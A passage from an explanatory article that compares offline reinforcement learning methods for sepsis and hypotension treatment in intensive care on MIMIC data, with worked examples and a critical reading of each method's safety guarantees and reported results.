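Neural networks add extrapolation error to this problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the offline algorithms then available scored lower on Atari video games than the single policy that had produced their data.

### Copying the clinicians

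Behaviour cloning avoids the problem because it does not estimate returns. It treats each recorded decision as an example to imitate and chooses the policy π that minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs. This average is small when the policy assigns high probability to the clinicians' actions. In the example, the cloned policy gives the vasopressor 70% of the time, the bolus 23% and the unusual combinations 7% in total, so survival stays at 79%.

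Cloning needs no reward and stays close to current practice, but it cannot learn that the bolus works better. It also copies how often clinicians chose each treatment but not their unrecorded reasons, so it gives the unusual combinations to 7% of patients at random. Recommending only the most common action removes this risk, but the policy can then suggest only the usual treatment.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), a sepsis study on MIMIC-III, describes a more dangerous form of copying, in which a model learns from the care of dying patients to stop vasopressors in severe shock. Guidelines call for more vasopressor as shock deepens, but doctors often stop the drug in dying patients when the aim of care changes to comfort. If the data don't label that change, a model can learn that stopping the drug is a valid response to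 severe shock. Methods that restrict the policy to common actions do not solve this, because withdrawal may be common among the sickest patients.

### Choosing only among familiar treatments

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), estimates returns but considers only actions that clinicians took reasonably often in similar states. In the version for a fixed list of actions, the policy is:

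π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those with p̂(a | s) ≥ τ

The term p̂(a | s) is the estimated probability that a clinician would choose action a in state s, and τ is a threshold. The same restriction applies to the maximum in the update rule, which keeps estimates that are too high by chance from raising the values of earlier states. With τ at 3%, BCQ excludes the ten combinations, at 0.7% each, and recommends the bolus.

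The method needs a good estimate of the clinicians' probabilities. Its original paper proves that it matches or beats the clinicians' policy when each action always has the same result in a given state. In intensive care, the same treatment can have different results in the same state, so the proof is at most a reason for optimism.

The threshold is also a percentage, while the reliability of an average depends on the number of cases. In a state with 20 recorded cases, a treatment given once has a share of 5% and passes. In a state with 5,000 cases, a treatment given 100 times has a share of 2% and fails, although 100 cases give a far more reliable average than one. BCQ is still used. *medR* (2026) applied it to fluid and vasopressor dosing in 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, with 25 possible actions.

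### Marking down rare treatments

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but lowers the estimates of those that clinicians rarely used. It chooses the Q-values that minimise the sum of two parts:

- the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target, r + γQ(s′, a′)
- α × (the average Q over all possible actions − the average Q over the actions clinicians took)

The first part fits the data. The second part penalises high values for actions in general and gives credit for high values on recorded actions, and α sets its weight. For the last decision in a stay, the solution is simple enough to write out. Each action's value is its recorded average minus (α/2) × (u/p − 1), where p is the action's share of the records and u is an equal share, here 1/12 because there are twelve actions. A rare action has a small p, so its deduction is large. In the example, the values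 come out like this:

| α | Low-dose vasopressor | Fluid bolus | Combination with three survivors | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | The combination |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.45 | Fluid bolus |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.18 | −4.47 | Low-dose vasopressor |

CQL makes the right choice when α lies between about 0.024 and 0.50. Below that range it still picks the lucky combination, and above it the policy repeats the clinicians' most common choice. The range depends on the scale of the reward. If survival scored 100 points instead of 1, both limits would be 100 times higher, so it isn't safe to copy α from a study with a different reward.

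*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, the learned values are a lower bound on the true values for the actions the learned policy prefers. The table uses a simpler version that spreads the penalty evenly over all actions, which raises the values of common treatments above their recorded averages. These values are used to rank treatments, not to forecast survival.

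In the Decision Points paper, Sharma and colleagues describe the same difficulty with ten actions. Eight are dangerous, one is the best choice, and one is a mediocre choice that clinicians usually make. CQL picks the mediocre action when its penalty is strong and dangerous actions when the penalty is weak. In their simulations, it did not reliably learn a safe policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related weakness in simulated walking robots, where CQL did worse as the share of random actions in the data grew. Doctors do not act at random, but wide variation in their treatment may cause a similar problem.

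### Assuming the worst, or keeping usual practice

Pessimistic Q-iteration (PQI), from *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), puts a filter ζ inside the update rule:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max [ζ(s′, a′) × Q(s′, a′)]

The filter equals 1 if a state-action pair makes up more than a share b of all records, and 0 otherwise. A poorly sampled action is therefore given a value of zero. The method needs an estimate of how densely the data cover each pair, but it doesn't need to know the clinicians' policy.

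Giving untested treatments a value of zero is pessimistic only if no reward is below zero. The blood pressure reward that Gottesman and colleagues designed runs from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible score. The filter would therefore make untested treatments look ideal unless researchers first shifted the rewards upwards.

Sharma and colleagues show a second weakness with an example they call a forest. Suppose 200 patients received a treatment and 180 survived, but they then passed through 100 different states, two patients in each. The evidence for the treatment is strong. But if the filter requires the equivalent of ten cases, it treats all 100 later states as worthless, and therefore also the treatment that led to them. Lowering the threshold lets in these states, but also a risky treatment whose results are equally scattered. In their simulations, PQI's average result in the worst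 5% of runs stayed poor even with fairly large datasets. Intensive-care records probably resemble the forest, since patients described by 29 or more features seldom share the same values after a few hours.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which sets the threshold as a number of cases, for settings where an existing policy, the baseline, already works tolerably well. If a state-action pair has fewer than N∧ cases, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best of the well-sampled actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10. With that threshold, the ten combinations in the example keep their combined 7% and the bolus gets 93%, for a survival rate of 83.5%.

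A variant can also take probability away from rare actions that look worse than the current estimate. If only one combination has no recorded deaths, it keeps its 0.7% probability, the bolus gets the remaining probability, and survival rises to 85.7%.

The original paper proves that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a small margin worse than the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline is known exactly, which is reasonable for software that is already running. In a hospital, however, researchers have to estimate the clinicians' policy, and Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB did much worse when it used an estimate. In the example, an estimate of 7% instead of 0.7% for one harmful combination would lead SPIBB to give it ten times as often as clinicians did. Decision Points RL also uses counts, but it leaves decisions to the clinician in states with few records, so it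 does not need to copy anyone's probabilities during learning.

### Three methods on the same vasopressor records

*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared behaviour cloning, CQL and BCQ on MIMIC-IV. The data cover the first intensive-care stays of 54,551 adults, divided into about 5.6 million hourly steps. Most of these patients were not in shock. Their average MAP was 82 mmHg, and only 18% of stays included a vasopressor. The policies choose the vasopressor dose level but not fluids, and the reward favours an adequate, stable MAP.

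| Policy | Mean dose level | Support coverage | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.76 | 0.72 | not estimated |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.77 | 0.72 | −98.0 |
| CQL | 0.76 | 0.72 | −97.7 |
| BCQ | 2.10 | 0.42 | −107.0 |

Support coverage is roughly the share of a policy's choices that the records support. All three policies gave more vasopressor at lower pressures. On these averages, CQL nearly matches the clinicians, much as a strong penalty reproduced their usual choices in the worked example.

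The BCQ result is harder to explain. Chun describes its departures from practice as conservative, but its mean dose level is almost three times the clinicians' and its coverage is much lower. BCQ is supposed to stay within the treatments found in the records, so this looks more like a problem with the training run or the threshold than with the method. Chun trained BCQ for 10,000 steps and the other two methods for 100,000, and a fair comparison would need at least equal training.

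Chun reports overlapping confidence intervals for the estimated values and does not claim that any method is best. Each hourly row also pairs the hour's vital signs with vasopressors given during that hour or shortly before it, so all three policies may have learned from the same-hour pairing error.

### Offering several treatments

If the records cannot show which policy is best, researchers can learn several instead. Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL*, proposed learning a set of policies that differ from each other but still resemble what clinicians do. They used 10,142 stays from MIMIC-III with at least three MAP readings below 65 mmHg, and defined 20 actions by combining four levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

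SODA-RL learns four policies at once. Its objective has a quality term, which favours closeness to the clinicians' behaviour, and a diversity term, which favours differences between the four. A safety mask removes any action that is too rare in similar states. At the main setting of 3%, an action needs to appear in about three of the 100 most similar recorded hours. SODA-RL does not choose the action with the highest average, so it is much less affected by a lucky streak like the three cases that misled the naive algorithm in the worked example. The researchers used the reward only after learning, to estimate each policy's value.

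They also trained versions without the mask or the diversity term, and kept only policies whose value estimate had an effective sample size of at least 50, from 3,142 test patients. The value of the clinicians' policy was 37.90.

| Version | Policies kept, of 4 | Estimated value | Times policies allowed a masked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, high diversity | 3 | 35.43 | 0 |
| Mask, no diversity | 4 | 36.74 | 0 |
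| No mask, high diversity | 2 | 41.74 | 29,230 |
| No mask, no diversity | 0 | none | none |

The policies that most freely used treatments with little or no record had the highest estimated value in the study, about 10% above the clinicians'. Overestimation would produce this pattern, though the table alone cannot prove that the value is wrong. The masked policies scored slightly below the clinicians. The researchers call this comparable, which is fair for a method meant to offer alternatives.

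For one 79-year-old patient two hours into intensive care, the first policy favoured a low vasopressor dose, the second favoured a medium dose, and the third spread its probability over several options. The clinician had given a low dose. The researchers saw such sets of policies as material for expert review and perhaps a trial. A doctor would still have to choose among the options without evidence about which is best for that patient.

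### When the goal changes

Q-values belong to one reward. If doctors decide that kidney function matters more than they first thought, the algorithm has to learn its Q-values again. A transition model, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state after each action, can serve any reward. The simplest way to build one is to count how often each change occurred in the records. A planning algorithm then computes the best policy for the chosen reward by repeating the following update until the values settle:

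Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states.

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, tested this on 5,939 hypotensive stays from MIMIC-IV, using 2,000 of them for training. They described each patient by four measurements: whether MAP was below 70, whether the coma score was below 12, whether oxygen transfer in the lungs was poor, and which of three bands creatinine fell into. This gives 24 states, and there are four actions: fluid, vasopressor, both or neither. They also barred any action whose share in the training data was below 3%. A table this small is easy to inspect, but it doesn't distinguish a MAP of 45 from a MAP of 69.

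A model this simple will get some things wrong, so it matters which things it predicts accurately. Counting, or maximum likelihood, is meant to predict every change as well as possible. Decision-focused learning instead picks the transition table whose policy has the highest estimated return. If the reward concerns blood pressure, the model's limited capacity is used to predict blood pressure.

This makes the model depend on the reward again. In the 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues mixed two rewards, one for MAP and creatinine and one for oxygen and consciousness. They trained with all the weight on the first and then shifted weight to the second. The decision-focused model's performance dropped sharply. The maximum-likelihood model was less sensitive to the change but scored low overall.

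Their own method, robust decision-focused learning, maximises the average return over the whole range of weights while keeping the return under the original reward above a set level. It did best on the new mixtures and kept its performance on the original one. For comatose patients, the researchers moved most of the weight to oxygen and consciousness, and the robust model again beat the other two.

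These returns are estimated from the same kind of records, and the method uses such an estimate as its training target. Its score can therefore rise because of errors in the estimate as well as because of better treatment. The learned tables can also describe the body incorrectly. In a simulated cancer treatment, the error in predicting drug concentration was 0.14 for maximum likelihood, 3.94 for the decision-focused model and 1.70 for the robust one. The last two models included an effect of tumour size on drug concentration, which maximum likelihood estimated as zero. In the hypotension data, the robust model also learned some changes in the opposite direction to the recorded average.

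The researchers want clinicians to inspect these models and catch implausible links. But a clinician who found one could not tell whether it was a mistake or a distortion that helps the policy, which removes much of the benefit of a readable model.

Multi-objective learning instead trains a single system that accepts the weights at the time of use. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three such methods with cloning, CQL and double deep Q-learning, a neural version of Q-learning with no safeguard for rare actions. The study used MIMIC-IV patients in general, and its two goals were survival and a short stay. Two of the new methods extend CQL. The third, PEDA DT, adapts a decision transformer, a network that reads a patient's history as a sequence and predicts the next action that fits a desired result.

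The researchers scored every policy with two estimators, one that reweights patients' records and one that fits a value function. The results with equal weight on both goals were:

| Method | Reweighted estimate | Width of its interval | Fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT | 0.881 | 0.270 | 0.575 |
| Conditioned CQL variant | 0.714 | 0.467 | 0.323 |
| Adaptive CQL variant | 0.874 | 0.387 | 0.255 |
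| Behaviour cloning | 0.475 | 0.393 | 0.565 |
| CQL | 0.883 | 0.006 | 0.546 |
| Double deep Q-learning | 0.664 | 0.032 | 0.571 |

The adaptive variant ranks near the top by one estimator and last by the other, while cloning ranks last by the first and third by the second. With all the weight on survival, unprotected Q-learning has the best fitted estimate. This is a reason to distrust that estimator, because a fitted value function can overrate the same rare actions as the policy does. PEDA DT, which Bansal and Sharma conclude is the most promising, scores well on both measures at equal weights, but with all the weight on survival, its reweighted estimate of 0.913 has an interval 0.62 wide. The benchmark shows that one trained system can accept different weights, but not whether any of its policies treats patients better.

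### Keeping the whole course of treatment within the records

BCQ and CQL guard against actions that are rare in a given state, but a series of common actions can also lead to a state that is rare in the data. A single fluid bolus is ordinary, but a patient given one every four hours may, by the end of a day, hold more fluid than almost anyone in the data, so later estimates have little data behind them. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, addresses this problem in sepsis with a method called OGSRL. It uses 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps.

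OGSRL first measures how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and dose. It then draws a boundary that leaves a small, preset share of the recorded combinations outside. The researchers call the resulting check a guardian. Next, the algorithm practises on simulated patients. Given a state and a dose, the simulator finds similar past cases and uses them to predict the next state. The algorithm maximises the reward, which is higher when organ failure is milder, under three limits:

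- how much of the treatment course falls outside the boundary
- how much time oxygen saturation spends below 92%
- how much time urine output spends below 0.5 mL per kg per hour

The method allows a high dose if similar patients received one, so the limit varies with the patient's condition. It sets no separate maximum dose.

The same learning algorithm matched clinicians' doses in 55% of decisions with the boundary and in about 4 of every 100,000 without it. Without the boundary, the simulation also could not produce a mortality estimate. Estimated mortality was 6.32% under standard care, 4.86% under CQL and 1.38% under OGSRL, 78% lower than under standard care.

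This 78% is a weak estimate from records. No patient received the treatment, and the deaths occurred in a simulator with the same nearest-neighbour design as the one used for training. A policy can learn a simulator's errors, which then look like successes when the policy is tested on a similar simulator.

The simulator also reproduces confounding by indication, so simulated patients on low doses tend to do well because the real patients who received low doses were less ill. The 13 features describing each patient make this worse, because they include neither MAP nor lactate, the two measurements that define septic shock. Two patients can therefore have identical features when only one is in shock.

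The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. ARISE FLUIDS found no clear difference in deaths between its two strategies, and preventing almost four in five deaths by changing doses would be a far larger effect than any such trials have found. Yan and colleagues present OGSRL as decision support and acknowledge that the data come from a single hospital system and that four-hour steps miss rapid changes. The theoretical guarantees concern staying close to the data and, under assumptions about the simulator, performing nearly as well as the data allow, but they do not protect against unrecorded confounding.

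## Changing treatment only where the records are dense, and deferring elsewhere

The methods described so far recommend a treatment for every patient, even when the records include few people in the same condition. Decision Points RL recommends a treatment only if many similar patients in the records received it and they did at least as well as the average for that condition. In all other states it defers, leaving the choice to the clinician. Sharma and colleagues built it for safe policy improvement, which aims for a policy that is no worse than the one that produced the data and better in the few states where the evidence supports a change.

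### Two conditions for a recommendation

An action a is allowed in state s if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Count:** n(s, a) ≥ N∧. The records hold at least N∧ cases in which clinicians gave a to a patient in state s.
- **Value:** Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s). The average return after those cases is no lower than the average return of all the cases in state s.

The hats mark estimates from the records, and researchers set the threshold N∧ in advance. Both averages describe what happened under the clinicians' own later care, so the value condition means that action a has an estimated advantage of zero or more. A state with at least one allowed action is a decision point.

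In an invented example, a patient has a MAP of 58 and the records contain 400 similar cases. Those cases have an average return of 2.16, and the threshold is 50.

| Treatment | Cases | Average return | Meets count condition | Meets value condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.0 | Yes | No |
| Low-dose vasopressor | 120 | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Fluid bolus | 60 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 20 | 2.8 | No | Yes |

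The method recommends the low-dose vasopressor. With a threshold of 10, it would recommend both treatments together, based on 20 cases. With a threshold of 150, only "none" has enough cases, and its return is below average, so the method would defer even though there are 400 similar cases. The woman with pneumonia in the first worked example had only 40 similar patients, so she would get no recommendation at a threshold of 50.

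The value condition makes no allowance for chance. Suppose average survival in a state is 80% and one treatment's true survival rate is 75%. If clinicians gave it 50 times, there is a 26% chance that at least 40 patients survived, which is enough for the treatment to pass. With 500 cases, the chance of passing falls below 1%. Fifty cases are therefore too few to support Sharma and colleagues' description of the method's changes as high-confidence improvements when survival differs by five percentage points. A difference of that size would be a large effect in a trial of blood pressure treatment.

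Clinicians also need not have disagreed at a decision point. If they left all 300 similar patients untreated, "none" has exactly the average return and passes, so the method recommends what clinicians already do.

### From a new patient to an answer

Two patients almost never share the same 29 features, so the version for hypotension works with neighbours instead of exact matches. It trains no model. It stores every hour of the training records with its features, its treatment and the return that followed, and then works through these steps for a new patient:

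1. Find all the stored hours within a distance r of the patient's current state. A ball tree, a data structure that groups nearby points, makes the search fast.
2. If there are N∧ or fewer, defer.
3. Average the returns of all these neighbours. This is V̂.
4. Sort the neighbours by treatment. Count each group and average its returns, which gives n and Q̂ for each treatment.
5. Drop every treatment that fails the count or the value condition.
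6. If none is left, defer. Otherwise recommend the treatment with the highest Q̂.

The search uses the weighted distance described earlier. Sharma and colleagues give the action a weight of 10,000 so that hours with different treatments don't match. If they number the actions 0 to 15, two such hours are at least 100 apart, far outside their radius of 10.

A larger radius finds more decision points, so the method defers less, but the neighbours resemble the new patient less. Sharma and colleagues do not say how they scaled the measurements, so it is hard to tell how similar patients must be to fall within a radius of 10. If they divided each measurement by its standard deviation, two patients who matched on everything else could differ in MAP by 2.6 standard deviations and still be neighbours. Patients would normally differ in the other 28 features too, and those differences would take up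 most of the distance allowed.

The count can also overstate the evidence. The theory behind the method takes only one neighbouring hour from each patient, but Sharma and colleagues use every neighbouring hour to reduce the variance of the estimates. A patient whose condition barely changes for 20 hours can contribute 20 neighbours with nearly the same return, so 50 cases could come from three people. This is quite likely here because half the total weight is on past treatment, which changes slowly within one stay.

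### One step ahead or several

The nearest-neighbour version plans one step ahead. Each Q̂ is the average outcome after clinicians gave the treatment and then carried on as usual, so the method picks the best treatment for this hour assuming that clinicians make every later choice. It never takes a maximum over uncertain later estimates, so it avoids the error that passes backwards through Q-learning. It also solves the "forest" problem that makes PQI fail. Patients can scatter into rarely seen states after a treatment without affecting the method, because it counts cases where the treatment began and uses the outcomes of whole stays.

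One-step planning misses treatments that are better only in combination with later recommendations. In the invented case above, the bolus had an average return of 2.2 and the vasopressor 2.3. Suppose that patients given the bolus usually reach another decision point an hour later, where the method would recommend a treatment with a return 0.3 higher than usual care. With a discount factor of 0.98, the bolus then has an expected return of about 2.49. If the vasopressor leads to no such opportunity, the bolus is the better choice, but one-step planning still recommends the vasopressor.

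Sharma and colleagues' second version, for problems with a short list of possible states, does plan several steps ahead. It finds the decision points and cuts everything else out of each patient's record. For each decision point and allowed action, it estimates three things from the shortened records: how likely each possible next decision point is, how much discounted reward patients collected on the way there, and how much to discount for the time it took. If one patient reached the next decision point after two hours and another after five, the discount is the average of 0.98² and 0.98⁵, or 0.93. These estimates form a semi-Markov model, the kind that Fatemi and colleagues proposed for medical decisions at uneven intervals. The policy iteration algorithm then computes the value of the current policy, switches to any allowed action that has a higher estimated value, and repeats until nothing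 changes.

Sharma and colleagues ran only the one-step version on the hypotension patients and list multi-step planning as future work. One-step planning has a practical advantage in a hospital because each estimate is a plain average over recorded cases, which a clinician who doubts a recommendation could look up.

### The safety theorem

The theorem for the nearest-neighbour version limits how much worse than the clinicians the new policy can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

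ρ(π_DP) − ρ(π_b) ≥ −[V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[ln(M / δ) / (2N∧)] − 3ε_r

The terms are:

- **ρ(π_DP) and ρ(π_b)** are the expected returns, from the start of a stay, of the new policy and of the clinicians' policy.
- **V_max** is the highest return possible.
- **γ** is the discount factor. The fraction 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so it is 50 when γ is 0.98. It enters because a small error at each step adds up.
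- **N∧** is the minimum number of cases.
- **M** is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the parts of the data where some treatment has at least N∧ cases. More regions mean more chances for one estimate to be badly wrong.
- **δ** is the probability that the guarantee fails.
- **ε_r** is the largest difference in true Q-value between two neighbours who received the same treatment. It appears three times because the proof moves from a patient to neighbouring cases, from there to the centre of a region, and back again.

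The proof uses the standard identity that the difference in value between two policies equals the average advantage of the new policy's actions relative to the old policy, multiplied by 1 / (1 − γ). In deferred states the two policies act the same way, so the advantage is zero. In the other states, the recommended action had an estimated advantage of zero or more, so its true advantage can be below zero by at most the error in the estimate. Averaged over many cases, that error is unlikely to be large.

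The guarantee limits the possible loss but does not ensure a gain. The limit depends on the number of well-covered regions, whereas the corresponding limits for SPIBB and PQI grow with the total number of states and actions, including those the policy would never use. Unlike SPIBB's guarantee, it also does not require knowing the clinicians' policy.

However, the proof assumes that the average return after a treatment equals, apart from chance, the treatment's true value in that state. This holds if clinicians' choices depended only on the information in the state. If they also depended on something outside the 29 features, such as heart function, the average is biased. More cases would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias, and the formula has no term for it.

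### The theorem in numbers

Sharma and colleagues used N∧ = 50 for hypotension but do not state a discount factor or calculate the limit for these patients. Zhang and colleagues used 0.98 in their own hypotension study. One step there was a move from one group of similar states to another, which could take several hours, so 0.98 per hour is only an assumption here. Suppose also that 1,000 regions cover the dense parts of the data, and accept a 5% probability of failure. Then:

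- ln(1,000 / 0.05) = 9.90
- 9.90 / (2 × 50) = 0.099, and its square root is 0.315
- 0.315 × 50 = 15.7

The guaranteed worst loss is therefore 15.7 times V_max, plus 3ε_r. If returns run from zero to V_max, as the theorem assumes, no policy can lose more than V_max, so this limit holds for every policy, even the most harmful one.

Other choices don't rescue it:

| N∧ | Regions | Discount factor | Worst loss, in multiples of V_max |
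|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.98 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| 12,400 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 1.24 million | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.1 |

To limit the loss to a tenth of V_max, each region would need about 1.2 million cases of the recommended treatment. The paper's whole training set has 28,944 transitions (recorded steps), spread over all patients, states and treatments. Even a tenth of V_max is a loose limit. If the reward of Gottesman and colleagues were raised by one point, to run from 0 to 1 an hour, V_max would be 50, and a tenth of it would equal the loss from five hours at a MAP of 40.

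The row with 500 cases in a single region shows the best result possible with this dataset at a discount factor of 0.98. The theorem counts each of the 500 training patients once, so no threshold above 500 could be met.

The limit may be a little worse than the formula indicates, because the factor of 2 in the denominator looks like a slip. The theorem for the discrete version has N∧ there, not 2N∧, and its proof supports N∧. The proof for the nearest-neighbour version reuses the same steps. Without the factor of 2, 15.7 becomes about 22.

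Deferral reduces the possible loss more than anything else, because the advantage is zero wherever the method defers and only the time patients spend at decision points can add to the loss. If that were 5% of the time, the same reasoning would put the possible loss at about 0.79 V_max instead of 15.7 V_max. This figure is rough, because the share of time comes from patients whom clinicians treated, and patients on the new policy might reach decision points more often. It is also still most of the value that could be lost, but it shows why a policy that seldom acts is safer than the headline formula implies.

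Sharma and colleagues are right that their guarantee is tighter than earlier ones. With 250 states, four actions and a threshold of 50, the discrete version's limit would be about 22 times V_max if every state and action were well covered. The main term of SPIBB's limit is about 540 times V_max. Both figures are far above V_max itself, so the comparison does not show whether either method is safe for a patient.

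The safety claim therefore rests on simulations, the policy's conservative design, an estimate of its value from past records, and a doctor's ability to review the few recommendations it makes.

The simulations support the design. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 100 squares, and the data come from a "careless expert" who makes the best move everywhere except in a few squares, where it makes the worst one 90% of the time. Sharma and colleagues generated 500 random datasets and looked at the average result in the worst 5% of them. Decision Points RL did better than the other methods on that measure and about as well on the overall average. Raising the threshold improved the worst results but lowered the average. On all five Atari games, however, the best threshold for Decision Points RL was 5 cases, the lowest value tried. Acting more often evidently improved results in the games, where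 a bad move harms nobody.

These tests favour the method in two ways. The careless expert makes systematic mistakes in a few places, where a method like this can find them. The grid position is also all the information there is, so the data contain no confounding. The simulations show that the method handles random variation well, but they can't show how it performs when a doctor acted on something the database did not record.

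### The hypotension experiment

Sharma and colleagues used records of 500 patients for training (28,944 recorded steps), 500 for validation (28,710 steps) and 1,000 for the final evaluation (58,033 steps). They compared Decision Points RL with SPIBB, PQI and CQL. SPIBB and PQI received the same sets of sufficiently common treatments as Decision Points RL, so differences between these three come from how each method uses them. The team tried thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 cases and a radius of 10, which they report gave the best results.

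With a threshold of 50, Decision Points RL deferred in more than 95% of states. It was also the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians'. The doubly robust estimate combines a model of the clinicians' choices with a model of the returns, and Sharma and colleagues expect both to be imperfect in parts of the data. They plot the values but do not give the size of the gain in the text.

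Evaluation patients have about 58 steps each, so if the deferral rate is the same in that group, the method makes fewer than three recommendations per patient. Sharma and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a doctor can review a few suggestions much faster than a constant stream. They don't describe the patients in the states where the method makes recommendations, or what it recommends for them, so readers can't judge from the paper whether the suggestions make clinical sense.

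The method can probably seldom recommend a fluid bolus, because the data contain too few examples. A recommendation needs 50 training steps within one neighbourhood. If doctors gave fluid in about 5% of hours, as in the data of Zhang and colleagues, each of the 12 actions that include fluid would average about 120 steps across all kinds of patient. The patients in the Decision Points study probably received more fluid, because they had to have more low readings to be included, but most recommendations are still likely to be for a vasopressor or no treatment. The method would then mostly leave the choice between fluid and vasopressors, which ARISE FLUIDS tested, to the doctor.

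It is also unclear whether the data came from MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. Sharma and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in October 2024 and published it in May 2025 in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The figures given here come from the preprint. Its main text names MIMIC-III, but its appendix cites the article that describes MIMIC-IV, without explaining the difference. The appendix takes its feature weights from the study by Gottesman and colleagues and describes them as derived on the same dataset and cohort, which would mean MIMIC-III. But the filters of Gottesman and colleagues left 1,733 patients, fewer than the 2,000 in this experiment, so the two cohorts cannot be identical. Which database was used matters for testing the policy on later patients, because only MIMIC-IV includes people treated after 2012.

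### Nineteen regions that fit on a page

Decision Points RL builds on an idea that its senior author, Doshi-Velez, and others had already applied to hypotension. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) proposed reducing each patient's stay to the few points where the records support more than one treatment. The full study, by Zhang and colleagues, followed in 2022 and used 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III. It has no safety theorem, and it aimed to produce a policy short enough for clinicians to read and criticise.

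The two methods define a decision point differently:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Decision Points RL |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,653 stays | 2,000 patients |
| Treatments | 4 | 16 |
| Weights in the similarity measure | Learned by predicting clinicians' choices | Set by a clinician |
| Decision point | At least two treatments, each given to 20 or more similar patients | At least one treatment with 50 or more similar cases and an average return or better |
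| Elsewhere | Assumes usual practice | Defers |
| Planning | Several steps | One step |
| Result | One recommendation for each of 19 groups | A separate search for each patient |

Zhang and colleagues began with 123 variables and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict what clinicians would do. They kept the 20 variables that helped most, along with others that clinicians thought important. A second model then learned a weight for each variable, also by predicting treatment. It scored the similarity of two patients from 0 to 1, and pairs scoring 0.95 or more counted as neighbours. This gives the most influence to whatever drives doctors' decisions, which is a sensible protection against confounding by indication to the extent that the database records the reasons for treatment.

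They trained on 11,739 stays and considered only the 102,844 hours in which a patient's MAP was below 65. They grouped the decision points among these hours into clusters by starting with one cluster and splitting it repeatedly. A cluster had to be split if the average of any standardised feature differed by more than 1, or one standard deviation, between patients who received different treatments. This limit is lenient, because treated patients could have an average MAP almost a full standard deviation lower than untreated ones and still share a cluster with them.

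A cluster also had to be split if more than 20% of patients' paths left it and came back within three steps. Such loops can make a planning algorithm wrongly choose treatments that keep a patient circling between the same states, so that in the model the stay never ends and the patient never dies.

The result was 19 decision regions in which more than 10 patients received each of several treatments. The researchers treated these regions as the states of a small model and solved it exactly, once for each of their three rewards. Discount factors of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9 led to consistent choices, the last two in earlier rounds of the work. They then estimated the value of each policy by reweighting the records of test patients:

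| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Trained on MAP | −0.44 | 771 |
| Trained on risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Trained on survival | −0.30 | 705 |

All three policies score above the clinicians, and the effective sample sizes are large for this field. Sun and Tang's sepsis estimates on hourly records had effective sample sizes of 50 or fewer. The regions explain most of this difference, because a policy that chooses only among common treatments, at a few points in each stay, agrees with clinicians often enough for most records to contribute to the estimate. The scores need careful interpretation, though. The policy trained on survival learned from a reward of 0 or 1, which can't produce −0.30, so the scores must be on a different scale from that reward.

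The main benefit was that Zhang and colleagues could inspect each recommendation and find suspicious ones. The learned policies mainly recommended vasopressors, alone or with fluid, in 7 or 8 regions, while clinicians mainly used them in 10. In regions 6 and 7, however, the policies were more aggressive than the clinicians and recommended both treatments. Patients in region 6 had already received high doses of both and needed a lot of oxygen, and doctors may have held back fluid to protect the patients' lungs. The researchers flagged these regions for further study.

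Regions 17 and 18 are the most worrying because they contain the patients with the most severe hypotension, yet the policy trained on MAP and the one trained on risk of death both recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients mostly died whatever doctors did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. Another possible cause is the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients, described earlier in sepsis data.

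These two rewards may also have contributed, because under both a patient loses points in each region visited and never gains any. With the reward based on risk of death, a patient who goes through five more regions at −0.5 each loses 2.5 points before discounting, while one who dies after the first loses 0.5. A treatment that ends the stay sooner can therefore score better than one that keeps a very sick patient alive longer. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this, but the survival reward doesn't subtract points at each region, and they don't list the policy trained on it among those that recommended no treatment.

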